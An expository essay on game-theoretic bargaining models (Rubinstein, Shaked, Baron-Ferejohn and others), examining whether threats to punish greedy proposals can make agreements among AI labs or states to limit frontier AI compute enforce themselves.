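# Whether agreements among several states or labs on frontier AI can enforce themselves by punishing deviant offers

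## What it means for an agreement to enforce itself

Frontier AI usually means the most capable AI systems of the day. A few companies, usually called labs, build these systems, and some of the people who run them want to go slower. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, one of the leading labs, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks has time to keep up. Deliberate slowing of this kind is called pacing.

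Suppose three labs would each accept a limit on frontier AI if the other two did too, but no court would hold them to it. Three states would be in much the same position, since there is no world government. Each company can slow its own pace but not the others', as *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes, and the same is true of countries. President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards in September 2026, as CBS News reported in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a government making them.

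An agreement is self-enforcing if each party, whether a state or a lab, keeps it because keeping it serves that party better than breaking it, given how the others would respond. It requires neither goodwill nor an outside enforcer. For example, a state that leaves its rival's spy satellites alone because it expects to lose its own if it attacks them is keeping a self-enforcing agreement, whether or not the agreement is written down.

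The parties to an AI agreement would divide permitted compute, meaning the chips each may run for training. In the pause that *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines, each side declares this compute to inspectors. The parties would also divide pace and market position, because a lab that slows down may lose commercial leadership to a rival, an objection that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) takes up. And they would settle who gets access to the benefits of AI, since broad limits forgo some of them, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), exempts safe uses such as self-driving cars.

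### Offers and violations

States can write any treaty in many ways, and they have to settle on one before they can keep it or cheat on it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, therefore argued that nearly every attempt at cooperation between states has two stages, whatever the subject. In the bargaining stage, the parties make, accept and reject offers, and nobody is bound yet. In the compliance stage, each party keeps or breaks the terms they agreed to.

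Suppose three labs, A, B and C, are negotiating over a fixed amount of training compute, and all of them expect the next proposal to be an equal split. Lab A instead proposes 40 percent for itself and 30 percent for each of the others. This is a deviant offer, meaning a proposal that differs from the one the parties' strategies prescribe at that point in the talks. Lab A has not broken a promise, because it has not made one, and it has not misused any compute. Now suppose the labs sign the equal split after all, and six months later Lab A secretly uses 40 percent of the compute to train a model. This is a violation, meaning an action that breaks an existing agreement.

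Punishing a deviant offer is different from punishing a violation of a signed agreement, though "punishing a deviation" can describe both. Labs B and C hear a deviant offer as soon as Lab A makes it, but they may discover a secret training run late or never. The three labs could therefore be excellent at punishing greedy proposals and still have no way of noticing a hidden data center. B and C respond to a deviant offer by rejecting it and proposing something else, which causes some delay. Their most likely response to a violation is to race again (defection restarts the race in the simple model of *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025)), and that brings back the danger they signed the agreement to avoid.

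Fearon's model separates bargaining from enforcement by assuming that how the parties punish violations does not depend on what happened in the talks. In practice the two might be connected, since a lab that felt bullied during the talks could be quicker to retaliate a year later. Still, anyone who argues that punishing deviant offers would also make the parties keep their agreement has to supply that connection, because the bargaining theory doesn't contain it.

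Expectations about compliance also strongly affect bargaining. If the parties expect no deal to survive the compliance stage, they have no reason to bargain seriously, and may hold out forever or sign something they don't intend to observe. If only one deal would survive, they have nothing to bargain over. Fearon, following John Nash and Thomas Schelling, reserves the term "bargaining problem" for the case where several agreements would be self-enforcing and the parties all prefer any of them to none but rank them differently.

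### Patience

A party's choice in either stage depends on how much it values future payoffs. Economists measure this with the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of payoff received one round later. It lies between 0 and 1, and is near 1 for a patient party. With δ = 0.9, a unit received next round is worth 0.9 now, and a unit received in two rounds is worth 0.81.

Parties may discount a later agreement because they are impatient or because the talks might collapse. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes that the mathematics can be read either way if the parties share the same discount rate and are neutral about risk. If the discounting reflects the risk of collapse, a δ of 0.9 means that each rejection has a 10 percent chance of ending the negotiation for good.

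In the compliance stage, patience helps sustain an agreement. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a lab in every round, while breaking it is worth 2 in that round and 0 afterward, because the others stop cooperating. If δ is the weight the lab gives the next round relative to the current one, keeping the agreement is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). This is at least 2 when δ is at least one half, so a lab with a δ of 0.9 complies and a lab with a δ of 0.3 cheats.

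Patience can delay agreement in the bargaining stage, so parties with a long view may not find cooperation easy. In Fearon's model, two states must choose between two deals, and each holds out for the one it prefers until the other gives way. As the states grow more patient, the preferred deal is worth more to them and they lose less by waiting, so both hold out longer and the expected delay grows without limit. The delays can still be modest. In one numerical case, where winning the standoff was 20 percent better than conceding and leaders discounted the future by 10 percent a year, the states agreed within a year about 63 percent of the time, even in the slowest equilibrium.

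### Two parties and one pie

In Fearon's model, states can choose between only two deals. AI labs would bargain mostly over things that can be divided in any proportion, above all compute. The standard model for dividing such things comes from Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982).

Two parties bargain over a pie of size 1. Party 1 proposes a division, and party 2 accepts or rejects it. If party 2 accepts, the game ends and each takes its share. If party 2 rejects, it makes a proposal in the next round and party 1 responds. They alternate like this with no deadline, and each round of delay multiplies the value of whatever they eventually get by δ, which is less than 1. If they never agree, both get zero.

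That zero is the disagreement payoff, which is what a party gets while there is no agreement. For a lab or a state, it would mostly be the value of continuing to race, so the pie is best thought of as how much more a limit is worth to the parties than racing.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing while the others stick to theirs. Rubinstein's game has a huge number of these. Ray (2006), in the lecture notes *Binding Agreements I*, constructs one for any division by having both parties always propose that division and always refuse anything worse. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so a 50-50 split and a 90-10 split can both be equilibrium outcomes.

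Many of these rest on bluffs. In the half-and-half version with δ = 0.9, if party 1 offers party 2 only 0.46, party 2's strategy is to refuse. Refusing gets party 2 a half share one round later, which is worth 0.45 today, so party 2 would lose 0.01 by carrying out its threat. The basic definition doesn't rule out such bluffs, because nobody makes the low offer as long as both parties follow their strategies.

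A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party can gain by departing at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Threats must therefore be credible, meaning that carrying one out would be the threatening party's best move when the time came. Adding this requirement leaves exactly one division.

The argument squeezes the proposer's share between an upper and a lower bound. Let M be the largest share a party can get in any subgame perfect equilibrium when it proposes, and let m be the smallest.

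A responder who rejects will be the proposer next round and can get at most M there, which is worth δM today. It will therefore accept any offer above δM, and the proposer is sure of at least the rest:

m ≥ 1 − δM.

The same responder can also count on at least m next round, so it never accepts less than δm. A proposer who wants a deal today can keep at most 1 − δm. Making an offer that is bound to fail doesn't help, because the other party then takes at least m next round and leaves at most 1 − m, worth δ(1 − m) today, which is less than 1 − δm. So

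M ≤ 1 − δm.

Put the two together and M − m ≤ δ(M − m). The gap between the best and the worst outcome is no bigger than a fraction of itself, and since it can't be negative it must be zero. M and m are the same number, that number satisfies M = 1 − δM, and so the first proposer gets

1/(1 + δ)

and the responder gets δ/(1 + δ).

With δ = 0.9, the proposer gets 1/1.9, about 0.526, and the responder gets 0.9/1.9, about 0.474. The responder's share is 0.9 times the proposer's, which is what rejecting the offer and proposing a round later would be worth to it now. It has no reason to wait, so the parties agree at once.

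Nobody can get more than the whole pie, so a responder accepts any share above 0.9 and a proposer gets at least 0.1. A responder therefore never settles for less than 0.09, so a proposer gets at most 0.91. That raises the proposer's minimum to 0.181, which lowers its maximum to about 0.837, and so on. Each step shrinks the range of possible proposer shares by a tenth, and the range converges to 0.526.

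Rubinstein's own proof is harder to follow. Rasmusen (2001) credits an easier proof to a 1986 survey by John Sutton and, more tentatively, to a 1984 paper by Avner Shaked and Sutton.

The proposer has an advantage because delay reduces the value of a deal, and the advantage shrinks as that loss gets smaller. At δ = 0.99 the split is about 0.503 to 0.497. Differences in patience matter much more. If party 1 has a discount factor of δ₁ and party 2 has δ₂, party 1 gets (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂) when it proposes first. With discount factors of 0.9 for party 1 and 0.8 for party 2, that share is about 0.714, and party 2 gets only about 0.357 even when it proposes first. Rubinstein also solved a version in which each round of talks costs a party a fixed sum. In that version, if party 1's cost is even slightly lower than party 2's, party 1 gets everything.

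### Why two parties cannot punish an offer

Suppose the two parties want to follow a norm of equal division. Party 1 should offer half, and if it asks for more, party 2 will punish it by rejecting the offer. Party 1 tests the norm by asking for 0.52 and offering 0.48.

If party 2 rejects the offer of 0.48, it proposes next round, where the most it can get in any subgame perfect equilibrium is 0.526, worth 0.474 today. That is less than 0.48, so party 2 accepts. Party 1 knows this, so the norm does not deter it from making the offer.

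Party 2 cannot be given a bigger reward for rejecting a greedy offer, because party 1 would not go along with it. If both understood that a party that rejects such an offer gets the entire pie in the next round, party 2 would gladly reject 0.48, since the whole pie a round later is worth 0.9 today. But party 1 would then have to accept nothing, and it does better by rejecting in turn, waiting a round, and offering party 2 a share of 0.95. Party 2 would take it, because holding out another round for the whole pie is worth only 0.9, and party 1 would keep 0.05. Party 2 therefore can't count on getting the whole pie, and repeating this reasoning shrinks its reward back to 0.526.

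To punish a deviant offer, the parties need at least two possible continuations of the game: a worse one for the offender and a better one for those who comply. Each must itself be an equilibrium, or the threat is not credible. In Rubinstein's game, rejection leads to the same equilibrium outcome whatever party 1 proposed, so the parties have no way to punish a deviant offer.

All of this assumes that the parties do nothing but talk until they agree. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the payoffs depend on how the two parties act between offers, and found that several perfect equilibria can then exist. Two labs that keep training models while they negotiate are more like Busch and Wen's parties than Rubinstein's, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the two-party result in practice.

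With a third party, the bargaining outcome is no longer unique, even when the parties only talk. Ray shows in his notes that if three or more parties must all consent and are patient enough, the threat of punishing deviant offers can support almost any division of the pie.

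## The view that punishing deviant offers can sustain any agreement

When labs can only negotiate, a greedy offer can be punished if there are three of them but not if there are two. Suppose lab 1 asks for too much, and the labs share an understanding that the next deal will then favor one of the labs it shortchanged. With two labs, lab 1 could escape this threat by offering its only opponent enough to accept. With three, it needs the consent of both opponents, and the total to be divided is too small to win over both.

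If punishing deviant offers can sustain any agreement, labs or states that want to limit frontier AI could choose whatever division of compute they think fair and hold one another to it during bargaining, without a court to enforce it. Avner Shaked devised the argument behind this view but never published it, and economists know it from John Sutton's 1986 survey. Carvalho (2015), in *Multiplayer Bargaining with Delayed Agreement*, credits the first proof to Herrero, whose 1985 London thesis covered three parties with a discount factor δ above 1/2. Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook *Bargaining and markets* (1990) presents the result in section 3.13.

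### The rules and the strategies

Three labs divide a pie of size 1. Labs 1, 2 and 3 take turns in that order, with one lab proposing a division each round and no deadline. A proposal passes only if both other labs accept it. As in Rubinstein's game, each failed round multiplies the value of a later deal by δ, and labs that never agree get zero.

The theorem is that if δ is at least 1/2, every division of the pie is the outcome of some subgame perfect equilibrium, with agreement in the first round. These divisions include equal thirds and one that gives 98 percent to lab 3, even though lab 1 makes the first proposal.

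*A Bargaining Game with Proposers in the Hot Seat* (2021) contains a compact version of Shaked's strategies. At every moment the labs have a standing division in mind, which the technical papers call a state. At the start it is the division they want to sustain, or the prescribed division. From then on they follow three rules:

1. The proposer proposes the standing division.
2. A responder accepts any offer worth at least δ times its own share of the standing division, and rejects anything lower.
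3. If a proposer asks for more than its own share of the standing division, the standing division changes at once, before the others respond. The new one gives everything to a single responder, the lowest-numbered one whose offer is below half.

When a proposer breaks the first rule in its own favor, at least one of the two responders is offered less than half of the pie, because the proposer keeps some of it.

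Only a greedy proposal changes the standing division, so a lab that rejects a good offer gets the same share one round later, when that share is worth less.

### Why no lab gains by departing

To show that these strategies are subgame perfect, it is enough to check one departure at a time. Discounting makes distant payoffs negligible, so if no player gains from a single departure, none gains from a series of them.

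A responder that rejects an offer expects to receive its share of the standing division one round later, which is worth δ times that share today. Under the second rule, it chooses the larger of the offer and this discounted share.

A proposer that follows the first rule gets its share of the standing division immediately. Asking for less would only reduce its share. If it asks for more, the third rule assigns the whole pie to a responder who was offered less than half. By rejecting the offer, that responder gets the whole pie a round later, which is worth δ today. Since δ is at least 1/2, the responder does better by rejecting, and the proposer ends up with nothing.

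This is the only step in the proof that uses the condition on δ. Suppose δ were 0.4 and the prescribed division gave lab 1 only 0.05 of the pie. Lab 1 could instead keep 0.1 and offer the others 0.45 each. Both would accept, because getting the whole pie a round later would be worth only 0.4 to either of them. When δ is 0.4, lab 1 can always keep just under 0.2 by offering each of the others slightly more than 0.4, so these threats can't enforce a division that gives it less than 0.2.

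The punishment also has to be credible. Suppose lab 1 has made a greedy proposal, lab 2 has rejected it, and the standing division now gives everything to lab 2. On its turn, lab 2 asks for everything. If labs 1 and 3 reject this, the standing division stays the same and they still expect nothing in the next round, so they lose nothing by accepting.

Lab 1 could escape a share of zero when it had a single opponent, but it can't when two other labs must consent. Take δ = 0.9 and suppose lab 1 holds out until its next turn, then offers lab 2 a share of 0.95, offers lab 3 nothing, and keeps 0.05. The 0.95 was enough to buy off a single opponent, but now lab 3 must also consent. Because lab 1 has asked for more than its standing share of zero, the standing division switches to give everything to lab 3. Lab 3 therefore rejects the offer, and lab 1 is back to nothing. If lab 1 instead keeps 0.04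 and offers the others 0.48 each, both offers are below half, so the standing division switches to give everything to lab 2, which rejects. To get both labs to accept, lab 1 would have to offer each of them at least 0.9, which adds up to more than the whole pie.

The other labs also have a reason to carry out the punishment. Suppose it is lab 3's turn to propose, and the standing division gives everything to lab 2. Lab 3 is supposed to propose that division. If it instead keeps 0.1 and offers lab 2 0.9, it becomes the deviant. The lowest-numbered responder offered less than half is now lab 1, the original offender, which rejects the offer and gets the whole pie, so lab 3 still gets nothing. The punishment depends only on the latest deviation, and it ensures that whichever lab deviates next does no better than it would have done by complying.

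When the labs are patient, the punishment can work without leaving the punished labs with zero. A lab offered zero is indifferent, because refusing would also bring it zero, and it might refuse out of spite. With δ = 0.9, the punishment could instead give 0.96 to the favored lab and 0.02 to each of the others. A punished lab then strictly prefers 0.02 now to 0.02 a round later, which is worth 0.018. The favored lab still strictly prefers to reject any offer below half, because 0.96 a round later is worth 0.864. These softer threats can sustain any prescribed division that gives every lab at least 0.02.

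In the strongest case for the view, a lab gains by rejecting a greedy offer. If everyone understands the strategies, nobody has to carry out the punishment.

### Three labs and a greedy demand

Suppose the three labs have a δ of 0.9 and want to sustain a division of 0.5 for lab 1, 0.3 for lab 2 and 0.2 for lab 3. Lab 1 might get the largest share because it already has the most chips. If lab 1 proposes that division, the others accept and the talks end in the first round.

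Lab 1 demands 0.6 instead, and offers 0.25 to lab 2 and 0.15 to lab 3. Both offers are below half, so the standing division switches to give everything to lab 2, the lower-numbered of the two. Lab 2 rejects the 0.25 because it can get 1 in the next round, which is worth 0.9 today. Lab 3 would have accepted its 0.15, since it now expects nothing from waiting, but the proposal needs both votes. In the second round, lab 2 proposes to keep the whole pie, and labs 1 and 3 accept.

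| Value in the first round | Lab 1 | Lab 2 | Lab 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed division | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| What lab 1 proposed | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| What the labs end up with | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Lab 1 has lost 0.5 by trying to gain 0.1, and lab 3 has lost its 0.2 without doing anything wrong. Carvalho notes that punishment schemes commonly hurt other players along with the offender. Here the harm to lab 3 makes lab 2's reward as large as possible.

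But the demand for 0.6 would have failed even without a special punishment. Suppose the labs expected to return to the prescribed division after any rejection. Lab 2 would then reject any offer below 0.27, the value of getting 0.3 a round later, and lab 3 would reject any offer below 0.18, the value of getting 0.2 a round later. Both offers are too low, so lab 1 would lose a round and end up with a share worth 0.45.

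Suppose lab 1 makes a smaller demand, asking for 0.54 and offering 0.275 to lab 2 and 0.185 to lab 3. If rejection only led back to the prescribed division, both labs would accept, since each offer is worth more than waiting, and lab 1 would gain 0.04. Without the punishment, lab 1 could demand up to 0.55. With it, lab 2 rejects 0.275 because rejecting is worth 0.9 to it. The theorem's threats are most useful against small encroachments like this one, which the other labs would otherwise accept to avoid delay.

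### How patient the parties must be

The same argument works for any number of parties above two, and the required patience falls as the number rises. With n parties, a greedy proposer faces n − 1 responders. It keeps something for itself, so they share less than 1, and at least one of them gets less than

1/(n − 1).

The biggest reward the others can promise that responder for rejecting is the whole pie in the next round, worth δ. It is therefore sure to prefer rejecting if

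δ ≥ 1/(n − 1).

With three parties the threshold is 1/2, with four it is 1/3, and with eleven it is 1/10. A greedy proposer in a large group has to divide its bribes among many parties, so each bribe is small and even a party that discounts the future heavily would rather reject it. Punishing an offer is therefore easier in larger groups in this model, although cooperation is usually harder in them.

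With two parties the threshold is 1/(2 − 1) = 1, and δ is always below 1 when delay makes an agreement worth less. The only responder can receive everything the proposer doesn't keep. If the proposer keeps less than 1 − δ, the responder is offered more than δ, which is all that even the whole pie would be worth after a rejection. So the most extreme punishment fails, and the argument in Rubinstein's game then rules out the milder ones.

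The result doesn't require a fixed rotation of proposers. Ray derives the threshold, as a strict inequality, for talks in which the first party to reject a proposal makes the next one. Under that procedure, a party that is supposed to accept a share of zero could instead reject it and propose something better for itself. Ray prevents this by punishing unwarranted rejections too. Another party turns down the rejector's next proposal and takes the pie, so the rejector gains nothing.

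Haller (1986), in *Non-cooperative bargaining of N ≥ 3 players*, extended the result to parties less patient than the threshold requires, covering every δ between 0 and 1, for talks in which the responders vote simultaneously. In Haller's strategies, as Carvalho presents them, any departure from the standing division, even a generous one, counts as an offense. The standing division then changes to give everything to whichever party proposes next, and both responders vote against the deviant proposal.

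This version rests on a weaker threat. Suppose three labs with a δ of 0.3 want to sustain equal thirds, and lab 1 proposes 0.36 for itself and 0.32 for each of the others. Labs 2 and 3 both reject this. Lab 2 gets the whole pie a round later, worth 0.3, and lab 3 gets nothing. Both would have done better if they had accepted. But one no vote defeats the proposal, and each expects the other to vote no, so neither gains by voting yes. The equilibrium is valid, but it depends on the two labs failing to coordinate on accepting an offer they both prefer.

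For three parties, the extension may not matter much. A δ below 1/2 means that each rejected offer reduces the value of a deal by more than half or, if the discounting reflects the risk of collapse, that the talks will probably end after each rejection. Labs that can make a new proposal every week or two would seldom be that impatient.

Carvalho also adapts Haller's strategies to show that, for any division and any round, there is an equilibrium in which the labs agree on that division in that round and no earlier. In another equilibrium they never agree, because every proposer asks for the whole pie and every responder rejects anything less. No proposal can satisfy two responders, so no lab can get a deal by changing its own behavior.

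### Procedures under which the threats fail

When the others decide that a lab should get nothing, the punishment works only if that lab accepts. It will accept only if it would also get nothing by holding out, which depends on the rules of the talks.

*A Bargaining Game with Proposers in the Hot Seat* changes one rule so that a rejected offer hurts only the party that made it. With probability 1 − δ, the rejected proposer drops out with nothing and the others continue bargaining without it. The paper's example is Belgium in 2019, where the Flemish nationalist party N-VA received the largest share of the vote, 16 percent, and so got the first chance to form a government. The other parties found its program unacceptable and eventually formed a government without it.

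Shaked's punishments do not work under this rule. Let δ be 0.9, and suppose the standing division gives everything to lab 1 while lab 2 is the proposer. Lab 2 then offers lab 3 nothing. If lab 3 rejects, there is a 10 percent chance that lab 2 drops out, leaving lab 3 to bargain with lab 1 alone and expect about 0.474. Rejecting is therefore worth about 0.047, so lab 3 won't accept zero. Many equilibria remain, including some in which the parties never agree, but they all give the parties the same expected payoffs. For three parties with a δ of 0.9, these payoffs are about 0.316 for the current proposer, 0.332 for the party that proposes next and 0.352 for the last in line.

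The threats also fail if the labs sign one at a time. Chae and Kim (2018), in *The effects of third-party transfers in sequential anchored bargaining*, analyzed talks in which one central party has to reach a deal with each of the others in turn, settling with one before approaching the next. Each step is a two-party negotiation, and the outcome is unique whatever the discount factors. With two other parties and a common discount factor of 0.9, the first to settle gets about 0.474, the second about 0.249, and the central party keeps about 0.277. A lab that tried to build an AI agreement out of separate deals like these would give up the punishments that Shaked's theorem relies on, because those punishments need a single package on which all the parties vote.

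### When a majority can decide

A unanimity rule gives every party a veto. In some groups, though, a majority can adopt a proposal over the objections of the rest, so a greedy proposer only has to satisfy a majority.

Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, modeled a legislature that divides a fixed benefit among its members' districts. In each session, chance picks one member to make a proposal. If a simple majority votes for it, the game ends, and otherwise the legislature tries again in the next session. The number of members, n, is odd. According to the study notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)*, the paper's second proposition is that any distribution of the benefits can be an equilibrium outcome if there are at least five members and

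1 > δ > (n + 2)/[2(n − 1)].

Five members need a δ above 7/8, seven need one above 3/4, and for very large legislatures the bound approaches 1/2.

The strategies resemble Shaked's. Every member proposes the prescribed distribution when its turn comes, and everyone votes for it. If a member proposes something else, a majority votes it down. The next proposer then offers a distribution that gives the offender nothing, and the same majority votes for it. If the next proposer doesn't make that offer, it becomes the offender and the others treat it the same way.

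The condition can't be met with three members, because (3 + 2)/[2(3 − 1)] is 5/4 and δ is never above 1. The result itself fails in this case, not just the proof. In a group of three, a proposer has its own vote and needs one more, so both of the others must vote no to stop it. If δ is 0.9, the proposer can keep 0.09 and offer the others 0.455 each, or 0.91 together. The whole pie in the next session is worth only 0.9, so no later division can make both of them better off for having waited. At least one will therefore vote yes if its vote can decide the outcome, and the proposal will pass. A proposer can always secure nearly 1 − δ in this way, here a tenth of the pie, whatever punishment the others threaten.

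With five members, the offender needs two more votes, so three of the other four can block its proposal. However it spreads its offers among the four, the three with the lowest offers get at most three quarters of the pie in total. The group can promise those three the entire pie in the next session, which is worth more to them than the offers if δ is above 3/4. Baron and Ferejohn's bound of 7/8 is stricter, presumably because the later steps of the punishment also need some margin.

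Later work gives weaker results for three members. Li (2014), in *Multiplicity of Equilibrium Payoffs in Three-Player Baron-Ferejohn Model*, found a vast range of equilibrium payoffs, which grows toward the whole feasible set as δ approaches 1. Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski (2018), in *Subgame perfect equilibria in majoritarian bargaining*, showed that for any division that gives all three members something, there is some discount factor at which a member proposes it and it passes. These results fit the calculation above, since the share a proposer can always secure, 1 − δ, approaches zero as the members become perfectly patient.

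Li's result also extends to a version in which each responder sees only its own offer, so punishment can support many equilibria even without public offers. This matters for private talks, where a lab might know what a rival has offered it but not what the rival has offered anyone else.

Any outcome is even easier to sustain if the members vote at the same time. In Osborne (2025), *Models in Political Economy*, everyone always proposes the same alternative, votes for it and votes against anything else. Every vote is unanimous, so no member can change the result, or gain, by changing only its own vote. This works for three members and for any discount factor, but it shares the weakness of Haller's version, which is that a member would vote against a proposal it prefers only because its vote makes no difference.

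These majority-rule results all concern a pie that the members can split in any proportion. An AI agreement might instead set one number for everyone, such as a common cap on the compute used in a training run. Cho and Duggan (2003) studied majority bargaining over a single dimension, where each member has a favorite point. As the members become more patient, the proposals that can pass in any pure-strategy subgame perfect equilibrium (one in which nobody randomizes) approach the median member's favorite. If three patient labs wanted caps of 10, 20 and 50 units and decided by majority, they would end up near 20. They could use threats to punish deviant offers when dividing shares of compute, but such threats couldn't move the cap far from 20.

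### What happens after the labs accept

Under the theorem, any division can be an equilibrium of the talks, assuming that the parties keep a deal once they accept it. In the model, once the last party accepts, each party receives its share and no one has another move. In the example, the threat of losing everything to lab 2 keeps lab 1 from demanding 0.6 during the talks, but that threat ends when the labs sign.

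## The view that the theorem leaves the outcome open

Threats can hold three labs to a deal that gives 98 percent to lab 3 as firmly as to an equal split. Many economists therefore treat the theorem as a problem, because if every division is an equilibrium, knowing that the parties are rational and patient isn't enough to predict the deal. Okbay (2012), in *One–Memory in Multiperson Bargaining*, calls this a loss of predictive power. A lab deciding whether to join talks on an AI limit would want to estimate its share, but the theorem allows any share from zero to 100 percent.

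The threats can enforce an unfair division as well as a fair one. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the labs expect labs 1 and 2 to get 0.01 each and lab 3 to get 0.98. If lab 1 proposes equal thirds instead, this counts as a greedy proposal under Shaked's rules. Lab 2 rejects its third of the pie in order to claim all of it a round later, and lab 1 gets nothing.

### Delay and deadlock

The same kind of threat can delay a deal that all three labs want, as in Carvalho's delay equilibria. Suppose the labs expect to agree on equal thirds, but not until round 10. In each of the first nine rounds, the proposer offers each lab about 0.105 of the pie as a placeholder, leaving the rest unallocated, and both responders reject the offer. Any other offer in those rounds triggers Haller's punishment, in which the next proposer gets everything.

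With δ = 0.9, a third of the pie in round 10 is worth only 0.129 in round 1, so lab 1 would much rather have its third at once. But if it proposes equal thirds in round 1, labs 2 and 3 vote no, lab 2 takes the whole pie in round 2, and lab 1 gets nothing. Lab 1 therefore does better to make the placeholder offer and wait. A responder can't speed up the deal either, because its yes vote has no effect while the other responder votes no. The labs lose 61 percent of the value of their deal, and no lab can prevent this alone.

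Carvalho's construction, like Haller's, depends on labs voting no only because a yes would change nothing. Patient labs can get stuck even without such votes. Suppose every proposer before round 10 asks for the whole pie and the others refuse. If a proposer offers anything else, the responder with the smaller offer expects to get the whole pie in the next round. That prospect is worth 0.9 of the pie now, and the smaller of two offers is never more than half, so that responder has good reason to refuse. If the labs follow the same strategies in every round, with no change at round 10, they never agree. Labs negotiating a slowdown would keep racing during each round of delay.

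### Strategies that ignore past offers

The usual way to get a single prediction is to allow only stationary strategies, under which labs ignore past offers and so can't punish them. Each lab makes the same proposal whenever its turn comes, and judges an offer only by comparing it with what it could get by waiting.

Call the shares that labs 1, 2 and 3 keep when they propose p₁, p₂ and p₃. When lab 1 proposes, lab 2 is one round away from its own turn, so it accepts δp₂. Lab 3 is two rounds away and accepts δ²p₃. Lab 1 offers no more than it has to, and the three shares add up to the whole pie:

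p₁ + δp₂ + δ²p₃ = 1.

When lab 2 proposes, lab 3 is next and lab 1 is last, so

p₂ + δp₃ + δ²p₁ = 1.

Multiply the second equation by δ and subtract it from the first. The terms in p₂ and p₃ cancel, which leaves

(1 − δ³)p₁ = 1 − δ,

and therefore

p₁ = 1/(1 + δ + δ²).

The same steps give the same value for p₂ and p₃. The current proposer, the next proposer and the last in line therefore get shares in the proportions 1, δ and δ². With δ = 0.9 the shares are about 0.369, 0.332 and 0.299, and with δ = 0.99 they are about 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330. Okbay credits this result, which extends Rubinstein's two-party split, to Herrero's thesis.

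Allowing only stationary strategies assumes away the point in dispute. Labs that ignore past offers can't punish them, so the punishment equilibria disappear. Okbay also reports an objection from a 1994 textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein. An equilibrium describes the parties' beliefs about one another as well as their actions. If lab 1 has demanded 80 percent on each of its last ten turns, stationary strategies require labs 2 and 3 to still expect it to ask for 36.9 percent next time, though real negotiators would have changed their minds long before then.

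### A preference for simple strategies

A better defense of stationary strategies would explain why parties choose them. Perhaps people prefer simple plans because they are easier to learn and carry out. But Shaked's strategies are also simple by one common measure, the number of situations a party must distinguish. With three labs there are only four: the prescribed division and the three divisions that give everything to one lab.

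*Multiperson Bargaining and Strategic Complexity* (Chatterjee and Sabourian, 2000) measures complexity by memory instead. A strategy that sometimes uses information from before the current stage of bargaining is more complex than an otherwise identical one that doesn't. Parties in the model care about payoffs first and prefer the simpler strategy only when payoffs are equal.

Even this slight preference for simplicity limits how long agreement can be delayed and makes the parties behave in a stationary way, but it doesn't narrow the range of divisions. Chatterjee and Sabourian use Nash equilibrium, which allows bluffs. Three labs can therefore follow the very simple strategies of always proposing 50-30-20 and refusing anything worse, even if some of those refusals would cost them money. To get the single stationary division, Chatterjee and Sabourian also have to add noise to the game. *Multilateral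 non-cooperative bargaining in a general utility space* cites them for the claim that parties who dislike complexity can be assumed to be stationary, but doesn't mention the noise.

Noise without the preference for simplicity makes both Herrero's and Haller's strategies fail. Carvalho (2013), in *Perfect Equilibria in Replies in Multiplayer Bargaining*, supposes that responders sometimes vote the wrong way by accident. A lab assigned a share of zero would otherwise gain nothing by holding out, but now it can wait for another lab to make a mistake.

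Carvalho restores the threats by rewarding labs that follow the rules. If a proposal fails, the labs that followed the rules in that round share the next pie, with the larger part going to whichever of them proposes sooner, and any lab that broke the rules gets nothing. A lab will then accept an offer of zero, because it would get a reward if the deal fell through by accident. Every division is again an equilibrium outcome, so mistakes alone don't determine what the labs will agree on.

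### Changing the rules of the talks

Other economists keep the parties' memories intact and change the bargaining procedure. In the games of Jun (1987) and of Chae and Yang (1988, 1994), as Chae and Kim describe them, one party offers a share to one other party. If the second party accepts, it leaves and the rest keep bargaining. In *Multilateral Bargaining* (Krishna and Serrano 1996), the proposer makes offers to everyone at once, and whoever accepts can leave. All these games have a unique subgame perfect equilibrium.

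A small example shows why it matters that a lab can accept its share and leave. Suppose labs 2 and 3 have threatened that if lab 1 asks for more than 0.2, lab 2 will get everything. Lab 1 asks for 0.35 anyway, offering 0.32 to lab 2 and 0.33 to lab 3. If both refuse, lab 3 gets nothing under the threat. If only lab 3 refuses, it bargains with lab 1 over the remaining 0.68, which is worth about 0.322 to it if it proposes next and δ is 0.9. Lab 3 is therefore better off accepting, whatever lab 2 does. Lab 2 can foresee that lab 3 will leave and won't help carry out the threat. If lab 2 refuses, it will bargain with lab 1 alone over the remaining 0.67, which is worth about 0.317 to it, so it accepts 0.32.

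In this example, the equilibrium offers leave both responders just willing to accept. If each gets x, then x must equal δ(1 − x)/(1 + δ), the value of bargaining with the proposer over what remains. This gives x = δ/(1 + 2δ), or about 0.321, and the proposer keeps about 0.357.

Exit makes sense for an inheritance, since an executor can pay one heir while the others are still arguing. It makes less sense for an AI limit that each lab accepts only if the other two do, because a lab can't collect its share of the gains from mutual restraint before that restraint begins. Exit also removes the extra equilibria only if responders can see everyone's shares. In *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals*, Baliga and Serrano (2001) let parties leave early but showed responders only their own shares, and again found several equilibrium outcomes.

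The expected payoffs in Driesen's 2021 paper, *A Bargaining Game with Proposers in the Hot Seat*, are unique for a different reason. Only a rejected proposer risks dropping out, so endless disagreement amounts to a lottery in which the labs drop out one by one until the last takes the whole pie. Each lab can therefore hold out for an expected share at least equal to its chance of winning. These chances add up to 1, so the shares use up the whole pie and leave nothing for threats to redistribute.

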